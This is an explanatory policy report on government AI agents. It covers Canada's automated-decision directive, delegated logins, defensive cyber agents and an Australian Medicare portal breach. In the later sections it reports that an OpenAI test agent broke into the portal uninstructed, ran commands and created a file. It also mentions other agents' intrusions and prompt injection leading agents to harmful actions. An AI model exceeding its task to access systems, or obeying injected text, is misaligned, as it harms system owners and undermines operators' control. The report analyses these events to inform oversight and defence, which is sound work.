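Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is one of the most detailed attempts to prevent this. The Treasury Board, which manages the federal government's administration, introduced it in 2019. It binds most federal departments, whereas the Canadian guide on agents is advice. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a department can't avoid the directive by having someone approve the output. Departments must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage of a project.

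Before using a system, a department completes a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The main requirements rise with the level:

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who makes the final decision | Explanation of a refusal | Outside review and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
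| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system may | A general one, such as a web page | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system may | An individual one | Review by at least one expert |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person | An individual one, sent with the refusal | Review by an expert; approval by the head of the department |
| IV | Very high; permanent | A person | An individual one, sent with the refusal | Review by at least two experts; approval by the Treasury Board |

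At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge the decision.

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most, because a person must make the final decision only at Level III and above. A department can move its system from Level III to Level II with good safeguards. If the system earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the assessment lowers its impact score by 15%. A system that scores 58% would then fall below 50%, into Level II, and no longer need a person to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but consultation and documentation also earn points, and neither reduces the financial harm to a claimant who is refused.

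The directive also assigns a level to a whole system rather than to each action, so an agent that both collects documents and refuses claims should get the level that refusing claims requires. The department could instead use two systems, provided the one that collects documents cannot close a claim.

### One claim in four parts

Suppose a federal benefit pays $900 a month, and a woman applies for it after losing one of her two jobs. Level III is easier to defend here than Level II. The department could argue for Level II because it can make back payments if it wrongly refuses her, but those won't undo an eviction. Under Level III, a person has to make the final decision whether to approve or refuse her claim.

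The work before that decision can still involve an agent. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* describes four degrees of autonomy from an OECD paper. A system may only recommend, act once a person approves, act unless a person stops it, or act with no human involvement. One agent could have a different degree for each part of the claim:

| Part of the claim | What the agent does | What a person does |
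|---|---|---|
| Gathering documents | Fetches records she has agreed to share and asks for missing ones, unless someone stops it | Decides whether to close a claim if documents never arrive |
| Checking eligibility | Compares the documents with each rule and recommends a finding, with its source | Resolves conflicts, such as two different dates for the end of her job |
| Granting | Calculates the award and pays it once a person approves | Checks the main facts and makes the decision |
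| Refusing | Lists the rules she may not meet and the evidence | Reads the evidence, gives her a chance to respond, decides and signs the reasons |

An agent that gathers documents can cause refusals that nobody records. If it asks for a payslip that doesn't exist and closes the claim after 30 days, the claimant gets no money, no explanation and perhaps no right of appeal. The department should treat closing an incomplete claim as a refusal.

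Granting a claim is safer than refusing one, because the claimant gets the money she needs and a correct payment that arrives early harms few people. But if the agent grants her $900 a month by mistake and the department notices after a year, she may owe $10,800 that she has already spent.

An agent can save staff time even if a person must make every decision. Suppose a department receives 10,000 claims a month and staff spend 20 minutes on each, or about 3,330 hours in all. The agent prepares the files, and 7,000 claims are clearly eligible. If the agent could grant those on its own, staff would spend 1,000 hours on the other 3,000. Having a person spend five minutes confirming each clear grant would add about 580 hours. The department would still save more than half of its staff time, provided that reviewers actually check each claim and don't approve it automatically, as tired reviewers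 tend to do.

A refusal letter should name the official who decided and state the legal rule, the facts she relied on, the agent's part in the decision and the deadline for an appeal. The official should write or correct the reasons herself, because an explanation the agent generates afterwards may not match her reasons for refusing. Someone else should hear the appeal, and the department should check whether a successful appeal reveals a fault that affects other people's claims. The tribunal's rulings on Robodebt could have exposed the problem in 2017 if the government had checked them in this way.

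### When a citizen hands over a login

Claimants may use their own AI agents to deal with a department's agent. Gleason expects people to approach the government through America.gov, an agency's website or an AI assistant they already use, and she wants agencies to prepare for all three. Claimants may be better equipped than officials for a while. Gleason said that staff at the federal health department and its Medicare agency had AI models for comparing documents but no agents.

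The easiest way to let an agent into a government account is to give it the password. Gleason warned that this can give the agent the same access as the account holder, even if she wants it to do only a few things. The risk grows as one account gives access to more services. Under current federal policy, agencies are moving to Login.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) promotes as a single account for many of them. A retiree who wants an agent to check on one application could also be letting it change her address, redirect a payment or withdraw a claim. A hidden instruction in an email could lead the agent to take any of these actions, and the agency's records would show that the retiree had taken it.

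OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) does not cover websites for services used only by representatives, although it encourages agencies to extend Login.gov to those sites. An agent with a borrowed password would still sign in the way the password's owner does. Gleason said a system has to establish both who the person is and whether the agent has permission to act for that person. She asked how people could limit an agent's authority, withdraw it and keep track of which tools they had authorised.

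Existing forms for delegating authority already set some limits on what a representative can see and do. The US tax agency has one form that lets a representative see a taxpayer's information and another that lets a qualified representative act for the taxpayer. Both list the particular taxes and years they cover, and the taxpayer can revoke them.

Software can do something similar with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program use part of someone's account on another service without their password. The retiree would log in to the agency's site herself and choose what to allow, such as "see the status of my application" for seven days. The site would then give the agent a token that works only for that purpose. She could cancel it from a list of everything she had authorised, without changing her password. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues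 (2025) propose extending this standard so that the credentials identify the user and the agent separately and record what the user has delegated. An agency could then tell from its logs whether the retiree or her agent had changed an address.

This works only if agencies divide the permissions for their services finely enough. If an agency offers a single permission called "manage my claim", a token issued for checking the claim's status can also be used to withdraw it, much as PocketOS's token for web domains could be used to delete a database. Agencies should also ask the citizen to confirm a few steps herself, through a channel the agent cannot use, including new bank details, the withdrawal of a claim and any declaration she could be prosecuted for getting wrong.

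Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from making mistakes within those limits. If a claimant allows it to submit a form and it guesses her income wrong, the agency receives a false statement with a valid authorization token. She should see the completed form before the agent submits it, and if the agency finds an error, it should distinguish an honest mistake from fraud.

The official method also has to be easier than sharing a password. Many older and disabled people already give their login to a relative because formal authorisation is slow, and they will give it to an agent too if the official method takes six screens and a letter in the post.

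## Agents in the defence of government and infrastructure networks

The case for letting an agent act alone is stronger in cyber defence than in most government work, because waiting for a person can itself cause harm. An official who takes a day to check a benefits claim delays one payment, but if a security team takes a day to approve disconnecting an infected computer, the intruder can use that day to break into other computers.

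### CISA's alert about attackers' agents

The main US government warning is CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. An agentic offensive framework is software in which LLM-based agents carry out stages of a cyber attack. Several began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's own security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

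CISA says it has observed and responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. It adds that the frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes, but do not change the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

CISA does not say how many incidents there were, who the victims were, how many attacks succeeded, what harm they did, or whether any reached operational technology. It also does not quantify the increase in speed. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also lists recent breaches at five federal departments, including Defense and Treasury, but the alert does not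 link any of them to AI agents. The alert is therefore good evidence that such attacks are happening, but not of how common or damaging they are.

Most of CISA's recommendations are long-established good practice. CISA advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, use phishing-resistant login methods, apply least privilege and divide networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. It also advises them to keep logs on a separate, protected platform, watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and rehearse their response to an attack. The next day, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, the bureau's own six-step approach to resilience (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

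CISA advises organisations to designate authorised users to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", which limit an intruder's reach, for example by disconnecting a computer. It does not recommend defensive agents, and "users" most naturally means people, but an operator would have to make the same decisions before letting an agent do this work.

### What the Five Eyes agencies asked for in June

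Leaders of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies that wrote the May guidance had already addressed executives on 22 June in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the most advanced AI models to transform attack and defence within months. They asked organisations to take five actions, none of which requires AI: expose fewer systems, install updates faster, deal with systems that no longer receive support, tighten access controls and prepare for incidents.

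In a separate passage on AI in defence, the leaders wrote that attackers already use AI to move faster and that defenders "must do the same." They said organisations that integrate AI tools into their security operations can find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software quality, monitor unusual behaviour and respond faster to incidents. They also warned that success would not come from having the most tools. They did not mention agents or specify how much a tool should do by itself.

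In May the same agencies had told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. That guidance mostly concerns what an agent may do, while the other document mostly concerns whether defenders should use AI at all. An AI tool can look for flaws in source code or unusual behaviour in logs without being able to change a live system.

Faster response is harder to reconcile with the May rule. A tool that gathers evidence for a person to review speeds up the response and needs only read access. But the fastest response comes from an agent that disconnects machines and disables accounts itself, which requires the kind of power that organisations should withhold under the May guidance. The June statement does not refer to that guidance or distinguish between the two kinds of response, so an executive who read only the later document could easily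 buy a product that the earlier one warns against.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closer to resolving this in September. In its *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, quotes a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A defender who crashes a server has to answer to everyone who was using it, while an attacker may not care. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the centre proposes estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first. These often advise a person and leave the system unchanged.

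This applies the May rule to single actions. Chismon concedes that the approach needs more research, because defenders cannot yet prove that a "low risk" action really is low-risk. For example, an agent might block a network route that looks unused and cut off a hospital that uses it once a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advised in November that agentic defence would eventually be the best answer to attackers' agents, but that it would take time to mature and basic security should come first.

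### Whether people are too slow

John Harmon of Elastic, a security vendor, told MeriTalk that defenders can't answer "machine-speed intrusions with only human-speed processes". He cited Elastic's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. MeriTalk does not report how many cases this average covers or how many involved agents, and Elastic benefits if agencies decide they need more automation.

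The usual figures for how quickly defenders respond also come from a vendor, and they are illustrative, not measured. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Roth recommends giving attackers less to reach by removing every feature, connection and long-lived credential that people do not need.

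Government figures suggest defenders have more time. According to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), the FBI reports that attackers in some incidents went from initial targeting to privileged access (the powers of an administrator) in less than three hours. Canadian officials also reported times under three hours for incidents involving cloud systems. These may be the fastest cases, and the time is measured from when the attacker picks a target, possibly before there is anything to detect. An hour's delay would be far too long against an eight-minute attack, but could be short enough against a three-hour one if the alarm came early.

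Figures on the number of attacks need similar care. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Greig reports that by late November, incident response firms were telling Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than in the previous year. These firms sell help with breaches, and their figures cover breaches of every kind. Infrawatch, a security intelligence company, has tracked 10,848 services running offensive frameworks, but these are installations, not attacks, and some may belong to legitimate testers.

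Defenders may not need an AI agent even if the eight-minute figure is right. A technician who takes an hour to disconnect a server may spend 58 minutes of it finding out who owns the server and who can give permission. Settling those questions in advance, as CISA recommends, would remove most of the delay. A conventional program can also isolate any laptop within seconds after its security software stops. Speed is a reason to use an LLM agent only where no fixed rule can distinguish an attack from ordinary work.

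The NCSC's latest annual review covers 337 incidents and concludes that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. Speed is therefore not the main reason that attacks succeed. The centre saw AI used in real attacks, but it did not enable any new class of attack. A water company with an unpatched server on the internet will probably gain more from patching it than from buying an agent to monitor it.

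### What the evidence on defensive agents covers

An operator choosing a defensive agent needs to know how much time it saves, how often it raises false alarms and how much damage its wrong responses do. The UK government says two pilots helped it find and patch more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across its systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. That is a useful result if the flaws were serious, but it is impossible to tell from the total how many were, or how many of them staff would have found anyway. Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* reports a claim by a co-founder of Ridge Security, a vendor, that its testing tool and a coding agent reduced one organisation's critical vulnerabilities from ten to zero in four runs.

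Both claims are about repairing flaws, and a team can test a repair before releasing it. Neither claim includes a false-alarm rate or covers how an agent behaves when it has to respond to an intruder on a live network.

The UK's proposed Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents, which look for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend against attacks in real time. Network owners would control the agents, according to The Record. The NCSC says the project needs AI that is reliable and explainable enough for live systems, and SecurityBrief UK reports that several elements need further research before deployment. The red agents should start in a sandbox, because they would do much the same work as the agents that attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's July tests.

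Defensive software often has deep access to thousands of machines, so a single error can affect all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. This is the best-known example of damage from defensive software, though it did not involve an agent.

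An operator can collect the missing figures itself by running the agent in read-only mode for a few months while investigators check each action it would have taken. If the agent would have isolated 400 laptops and investigators confirm real attacks on 20 of them, 5% of its alarms were correct. The investigators should also count the attacks it missed.

### Comparing a wrong action with a delay

Whether a 5% chance of an attack is enough to act on depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *C* the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm if the attack is real and the agent waits for a person. Acting immediately has the lower expected harm when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

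The figures below are invented. They are based on a person taking 30 minutes to respond to the first three kinds of alarm, and an on-duty operator at the water plant taking five minutes to respond to the fourth.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly (*C*) | Extra loss from waiting (*L*) | Probability needed | Authorise in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | $1 for storage | $2,000, because the attacker may erase evidence | 0.05% | Yes |
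| Isolate an office laptop | $100, because an employee loses an hour or two | $10,000, because the attacker may reach other machines | 1% | Yes, up to a set number an hour |
| Disable an administrator's account | $5,000, because maintenance stops | $100,000, because the attacker may take over many systems | 5% | Only with a second sign of attack and another administrator available |
| Disconnect a water plant's control server | $2 million, because staff lose their view of the plant and may have to run it by hand | $250,000, because the attacker may change settings before the operator reacts | 89% | No |

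Isolating laptops is clearly worthwhile when 5% of alarms are real. Acting on all 400 alarms would waste $38,000 on the 380 false ones and prevent $200,000 of losses from the other 20. The number of laptops that can be isolated is limited because disruption can grow faster than that number. Isolating one laptop inconveniences one employee, but isolating 2,000 could close a benefits call centre. A real attack that spreads quickly will also reach the limit, so someone has to be on call to raise it.

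One alarm is not enough to decide whether to act on the administrator's account, because the probability of compromise is close to the threshold of about 5% and the inputs are guesses. If a second, independent sign, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, raises the probability to 50%, the expected loss is $50,000 from waiting and $2,500 from acting. But if the account belongs to the only person who can repair an emergency phone system, a wrong action might cost $200,000, which would raise the threshold to 67%.

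A single alarm with a 5% chance of being right could not justify disconnecting the control server, but waiting is not safe either. In *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a notice from the Virginia Department of Health, federal agencies warn that hacktivists have entered control devices in the water, food and energy sectors, with effects that include physical damage. ExecutiveGov reports that such attacks have also forced operators to use manual procedures. A mistaken disconnection could also force them to do this.

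The utility can improve this choice by finding a less drastic action. Suppose it can cut the plant's remote maintenance link and leave the control server running. If cutting the link by mistake costs $2,000 for a technician's visit, and cutting it in time prevents the same $250,000 loss, the threshold falls to 0.8%. The utility could then authorise the agent, or a much simpler program, to cut the link, after first confirming that the plant runs safely without it. Cutting the link won't stop an intruder who has already left malicious software inside.

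If nobody at the plant can respond until morning, the extra loss from waiting might be $5 million and the threshold for disconnecting the server falls to 29%. That is still well above 5%, so the utility would do better to pay for someone on call. It should arrange this before an attack, because Legal 500 warns that outside responders may be unavailable when many organisations need them at once. The formula measures every harm in money, so where a wrong action could injure someone or contaminate drinking water, the utility should keep the decision with a qualified person even if the calculation supports letting the agent act.

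Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, reaches a similar position in Global Security Mag. He would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with clear owners, fixed checks and tested ways to undo them. He would require human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects. His company may benefit from this advice, but the advice closely matches CISA's call for organisations to approve and test containment actions beforehand.

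### An agent that reads what attackers write

Cybersecurity agencies warned in May that "every individual component in an agentic AI system widens the attack surface," according to Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026). A defensive agent is an especially valuable target because it may be able to read logs from every part of an organisation and disable any account. An intruder who stole its credentials could lock out the people trying to stop the attack.

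A defensive agent is also unusually exposed to prompt injection. Unlike a purchasing agent, which can refuse documents from unknown senders, it has to examine suspicious emails, files and log entries, some of which contain text written by attackers. That text might cause the agent to ignore an intrusion or isolate healthy machines. The 5% figure from the trial may not hold in such attacks, because an attacker who knows how the agent works can trigger false alarms on purpose.

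As with the procurement agent, the operator can reduce this risk by separating reading from acting. One agent reads the evidence, but it can send only the name of a machine or account and one of a few permitted requests, such as "isolate", to a separate program. The program, which contains no language model, checks the request against the hourly limit and a list of protected systems before carrying it out. If the limit is 20 laptops an hour, a hidden instruction could still cause that many to be wrongly isolated, but it could not disconnect the water plant.

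An agent that has been tricked into not reporting an attack is hard to notice. Conventional alarms should therefore keep running alongside the agent, which should not be able to switch them off. Staff can also stage harmless test attacks to see whether the agent reports them, much as an agency can plant errors to test its human reviewers.

Giving the agent wide read access creates a risk, because logs can contain passwords and personal information. The operator should remove these before the agent reads the logs, especially if a vendor hosts the model. The security team also needs emergency accounts that the agent can't disable, and a way to shut the agent down that works when the main network is offline.

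## An outside agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI says nobody had told it to, whereas the agents in CISA's alert worked for attackers. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had not bought the agent and had no say in what it did. Reuters thought this might be the first known case of an AI agent breaking into a government website, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

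### From a research task to a break-in

Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events.

OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can look up Medicare figures. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or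 password.

The portal was one of several sites involved, though reports differ on the number. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* mentions three government websites, while Information Age reported in October that OpenAI had confirmed at least five, some of them run by states. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

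### What the agent accessed, according to OpenAI

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or established ongoing access. The agent also saw non-public aggregate statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

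This account comes mainly from OpenAI, which holds the agent's records and has an interest in a reassuring result. Services Australia's staff confirmed that the weakness existed, and ITPro reports that the portal does not contain individuals' private data, so the agent could not have found any there. But the government has not released the full report of its review, and outsiders can't check the list of what the agent read.

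Although the test file is small, it may be important because an agent that can create a file on a server may also be able to alter one. A wrong figure in a table of Medicare spending could mislead researchers for years. In the part of its email that Information Age quotes, OpenAI rules out deletions but doesn't mention alterations.

### The 92 days before the Prime Minister's office knew

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The team was reviewing old tests because other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tips from the public.

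Services Australia's security staff checked that inbox once a day. They noticed the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. They notified the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

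By Australian dates, OpenAI recorded the break-in 54 days after it happened. The email followed 29 days later, and the central bodies found out nine days after that. The break-in and the email were therefore 83 days apart, and American dates give the same figure. Press reports usually say 84 days because they count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He apologised and said it should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI had also missed an easier opportunity on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the break-in, according to Antena 3's *Culmea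 ironiei*. Antena 3 also reports that OpenAI's staff used AI to draft parts of the email, although people checked the final version. The AI drafting embarrassed the company, but the choice of address probably did more harm.

Services Australia lost time too. Its security operations centre works around the clock, but the email sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, yet the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

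Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, says in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, its records of 19 June would have expired on 17 September, a week after the email and five days before it contacted OpenAI. He also mentions that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

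### Why rules for an agency's own agents do not apply

The Five Eyes guidance covers how an organisation should choose, restrict and supervise an agent. Services Australia could do none of this because it had not deployed the agent. It had granted no permissions that it could narrow, and it had no approval queue, session record or stop button. It also had no contract with OpenAI covering the agent, so it could not divide duties between named staff and OpenAI, as the water utility did with the vendor of its billing agent. Only OpenAI, as both developer and operator, could have applied those controls.

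The portal's server handled the agent as an anonymous visitor. A criminal or a curious student could have exploited the same weakness, and Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated". He accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. He advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. That advice is convenient for OpenAI, whose agent had just entered one of those websites, but it is sound because an agency can't know who else is running agents or what instructions those agents have.

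Services Australia's remaining options were therefore ordinary security measures. It could have published its statistics as fixed files on a server that held nothing else, leaving visitors no reporting program to misuse. It could have set an alarm to go off if a public web server started listing its own files. It could also have routed security tips straight to its night staff.

### Why no criminal investigation followed

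When the incident became public in late September, Marles said it "definitely does raise questions" about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The government set up a taskforce partly to examine this, though The Insider reports that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had. In November the Australian Federal Police said it had "not received a formal report of crime", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The police had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage.

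This does not mean detectives examined the evidence and cleared OpenAI. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made a formal report itself. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on that. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

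A prosecution would have been difficult. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend to cause that access and know it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to prove the offence against OpenAI or someone who worked there. If an employee had told the agent to break into the portal, the agent would have been the employee's tool, and the employee's intention would have been enough. But OpenAI says the model took actions the company did not intend, and no published evidence contradicts this.

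Prosecutors could try to attribute the agent's act to the company. The Code makes a company responsible for the conduct of its employees, agents and officers, but parliament wrote "agent" with people and firms in mind, and it is unclear whether the word could include software. Prosecutors would also have to prove the company's own state of mind, for instance by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Knowing that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions makes a company reckless at most, and recklessness isn't enough for this offence. A defence lawyer could also question whether files on a server that didn't require a password were "restricted".

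*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, describes other legal routes, including data breach notices and civil claims for serious invasions of privacy. Both depend on personal information, which the agent apparently did not obtain.

### What ministers decided on 10 November and what they proposed

In December 2025 the Australian government dropped earlier proposals for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing law. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this to regulating drones with road rules, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan because it avoided complicated new laws for a changing technology. Albanese reversed course in July 2026 and promised national AI standards. No one in his government yet knew about the Medicare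 break-in, which later gave ministers a concrete case for the standards.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from its rapid review and accepted all of them. Accepting a recommendation commits the government to less than some headlines suggested, because several recommendations only ask officials to consider an option:

| Measure | Position after 10 November | What remains to settle |
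|---|---|---|
| Stocktake of government systems | Decided: the Home Affairs department has ordered it by March 2027 | Agencies still have to repair or retire the weak systems they find |
| Incident reports by AI companies | Ministers intend to make them mandatory | The law itself, the deadline and what starts the clock |
| AI safety regulator | Proposed | Parliament has to create it and give it powers |
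| Safety duties for companies that develop the most advanced models | Proposed, with "significant penalties" | The exact duties and who must follow them |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Under consideration by two departments and the federal police | Whether to create it at all |

Ministers expect to give details of the national standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce the legislation in 2027.

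The stocktake is the only measure in the table that concerns the government's own weaknesses. It should identify settings that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews. The publication describes the Medicare portal as an older system. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between somebody detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is roughly right, a list agencies finish in March will need constant updating. In October researchers had already used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and agencies took several government websites offline to repair them.

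Under the proposal, besides notifying the government of incidents quickly, companies would have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and allow independent evaluation of their models. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and respond to changes in the standards, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models. The government's 2025 plan for the institute gave it A$30 million and an advisory role without legal powers, so the regulator would have to enforce the duties.

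The possible offence would avoid the problem of intent. Prosecutors would have to show that a company had developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct, and that it had failed to take "reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Companies have a defence if they had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery.

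Applying the idea to AI raises at least two difficulties. The first is that a court might not find "harmful conduct", because the Medicare agent did little damage and Albanese called the direct implications minor. The second is that the offence as described would also apply to the company that developed the model. That was simple in June, when OpenAI was both developer and operator. But if a hospital switched off a model's safeguards and its agent then broke into another hospital, the developer might have taken every reasonable step and the operator none.

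### OpenAI's position and the critics' objections

OpenAI maintains that the break-in was unintentional. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company has promised to notify affected organisations immediately, send regular updates and monitor models more closely during training. It is also reviewing agents' tests back to November 2025, which involves about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day.

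According to The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. Anthropic said it had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none, and that it would notify the authorities within days if it found any. The companies backed the reporting duty in October, before ministers raised the possibility of a new criminal offence.

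Several Australian AI experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate serious incidents, and how anyone would know they were competent. Hiring them will be hard, because AI companies want the same specialists and usually pay more.

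The government also has conflicting aims. It wants OpenAI and its competitors to train models in Australia, partly because this would give the authorities more "access and influence". Heavy penalties from a regulator could make the country less attractive to these companies. The tabled messages show that ministers' staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before the government was ready. A law that set a date for public disclosure would mean that neither side could choose the timing.

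### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while organisations train or test AI agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The practices are mainly for organisations working with highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They came too late to apply to the Medicare case and would not have bound OpenAI, but they supply terms that Australian law still lacks.

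A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Control incidents include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment, according to National Law Review.

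"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection, or by a model that somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave, as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The distinction helps investigators decide what to look for. After a prompt injection, they need to find the hidden text and who wrote it, whereas after an uninstructed action they need to find out why the agent left its task and whether similar agents would do the same.

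The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare.** Operators restrict each agent to the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed sites, and start a test only when senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect.** They define what each agent may do and monitor the model, its software, the computer and the network. They also plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.
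- **Respond.** They shut down the agent, pause similar ones and preserve the model, its logs and even the actions that controls refused.
- **Recover.** They rebuild from clean copies, check that every control works, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.
- **Report.** They notify the organisations whose systems an agent compromised, meet any legal duties, share further details with NIST and the National Security Agency, and inform the public where appropriate.

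A list of permitted sites might not have stopped the Medicare agent, because anyone setting up a research task on Australian medical spending could reasonably have included the Medicare statistics portal. The gateway would also have had to distinguish an ordinary request for a table from an attempt to run commands. Monitoring could have helped more, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done.

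### The Medicare case and two variants

Changing the facts slightly makes the definition easier to judge. In the first variant below, the agent reads an instruction to break into the portal, which an attacker has hidden on a web page, and breaks in. In the second, the agent tries to break in without any hidden instruction, but OpenAI's gateway blocks the attempt before it reaches the server.

| Case | Classification | What the practices mean for reporting | Who is to blame first |
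|---|---|---|---|
| The case as OpenAI describes it | Control incident for OpenAI; cyber security incident for Services Australia | OpenAI tells Services Australia and voluntarily tells the US agencies what its agent did and why | OpenAI, as developer and operator |
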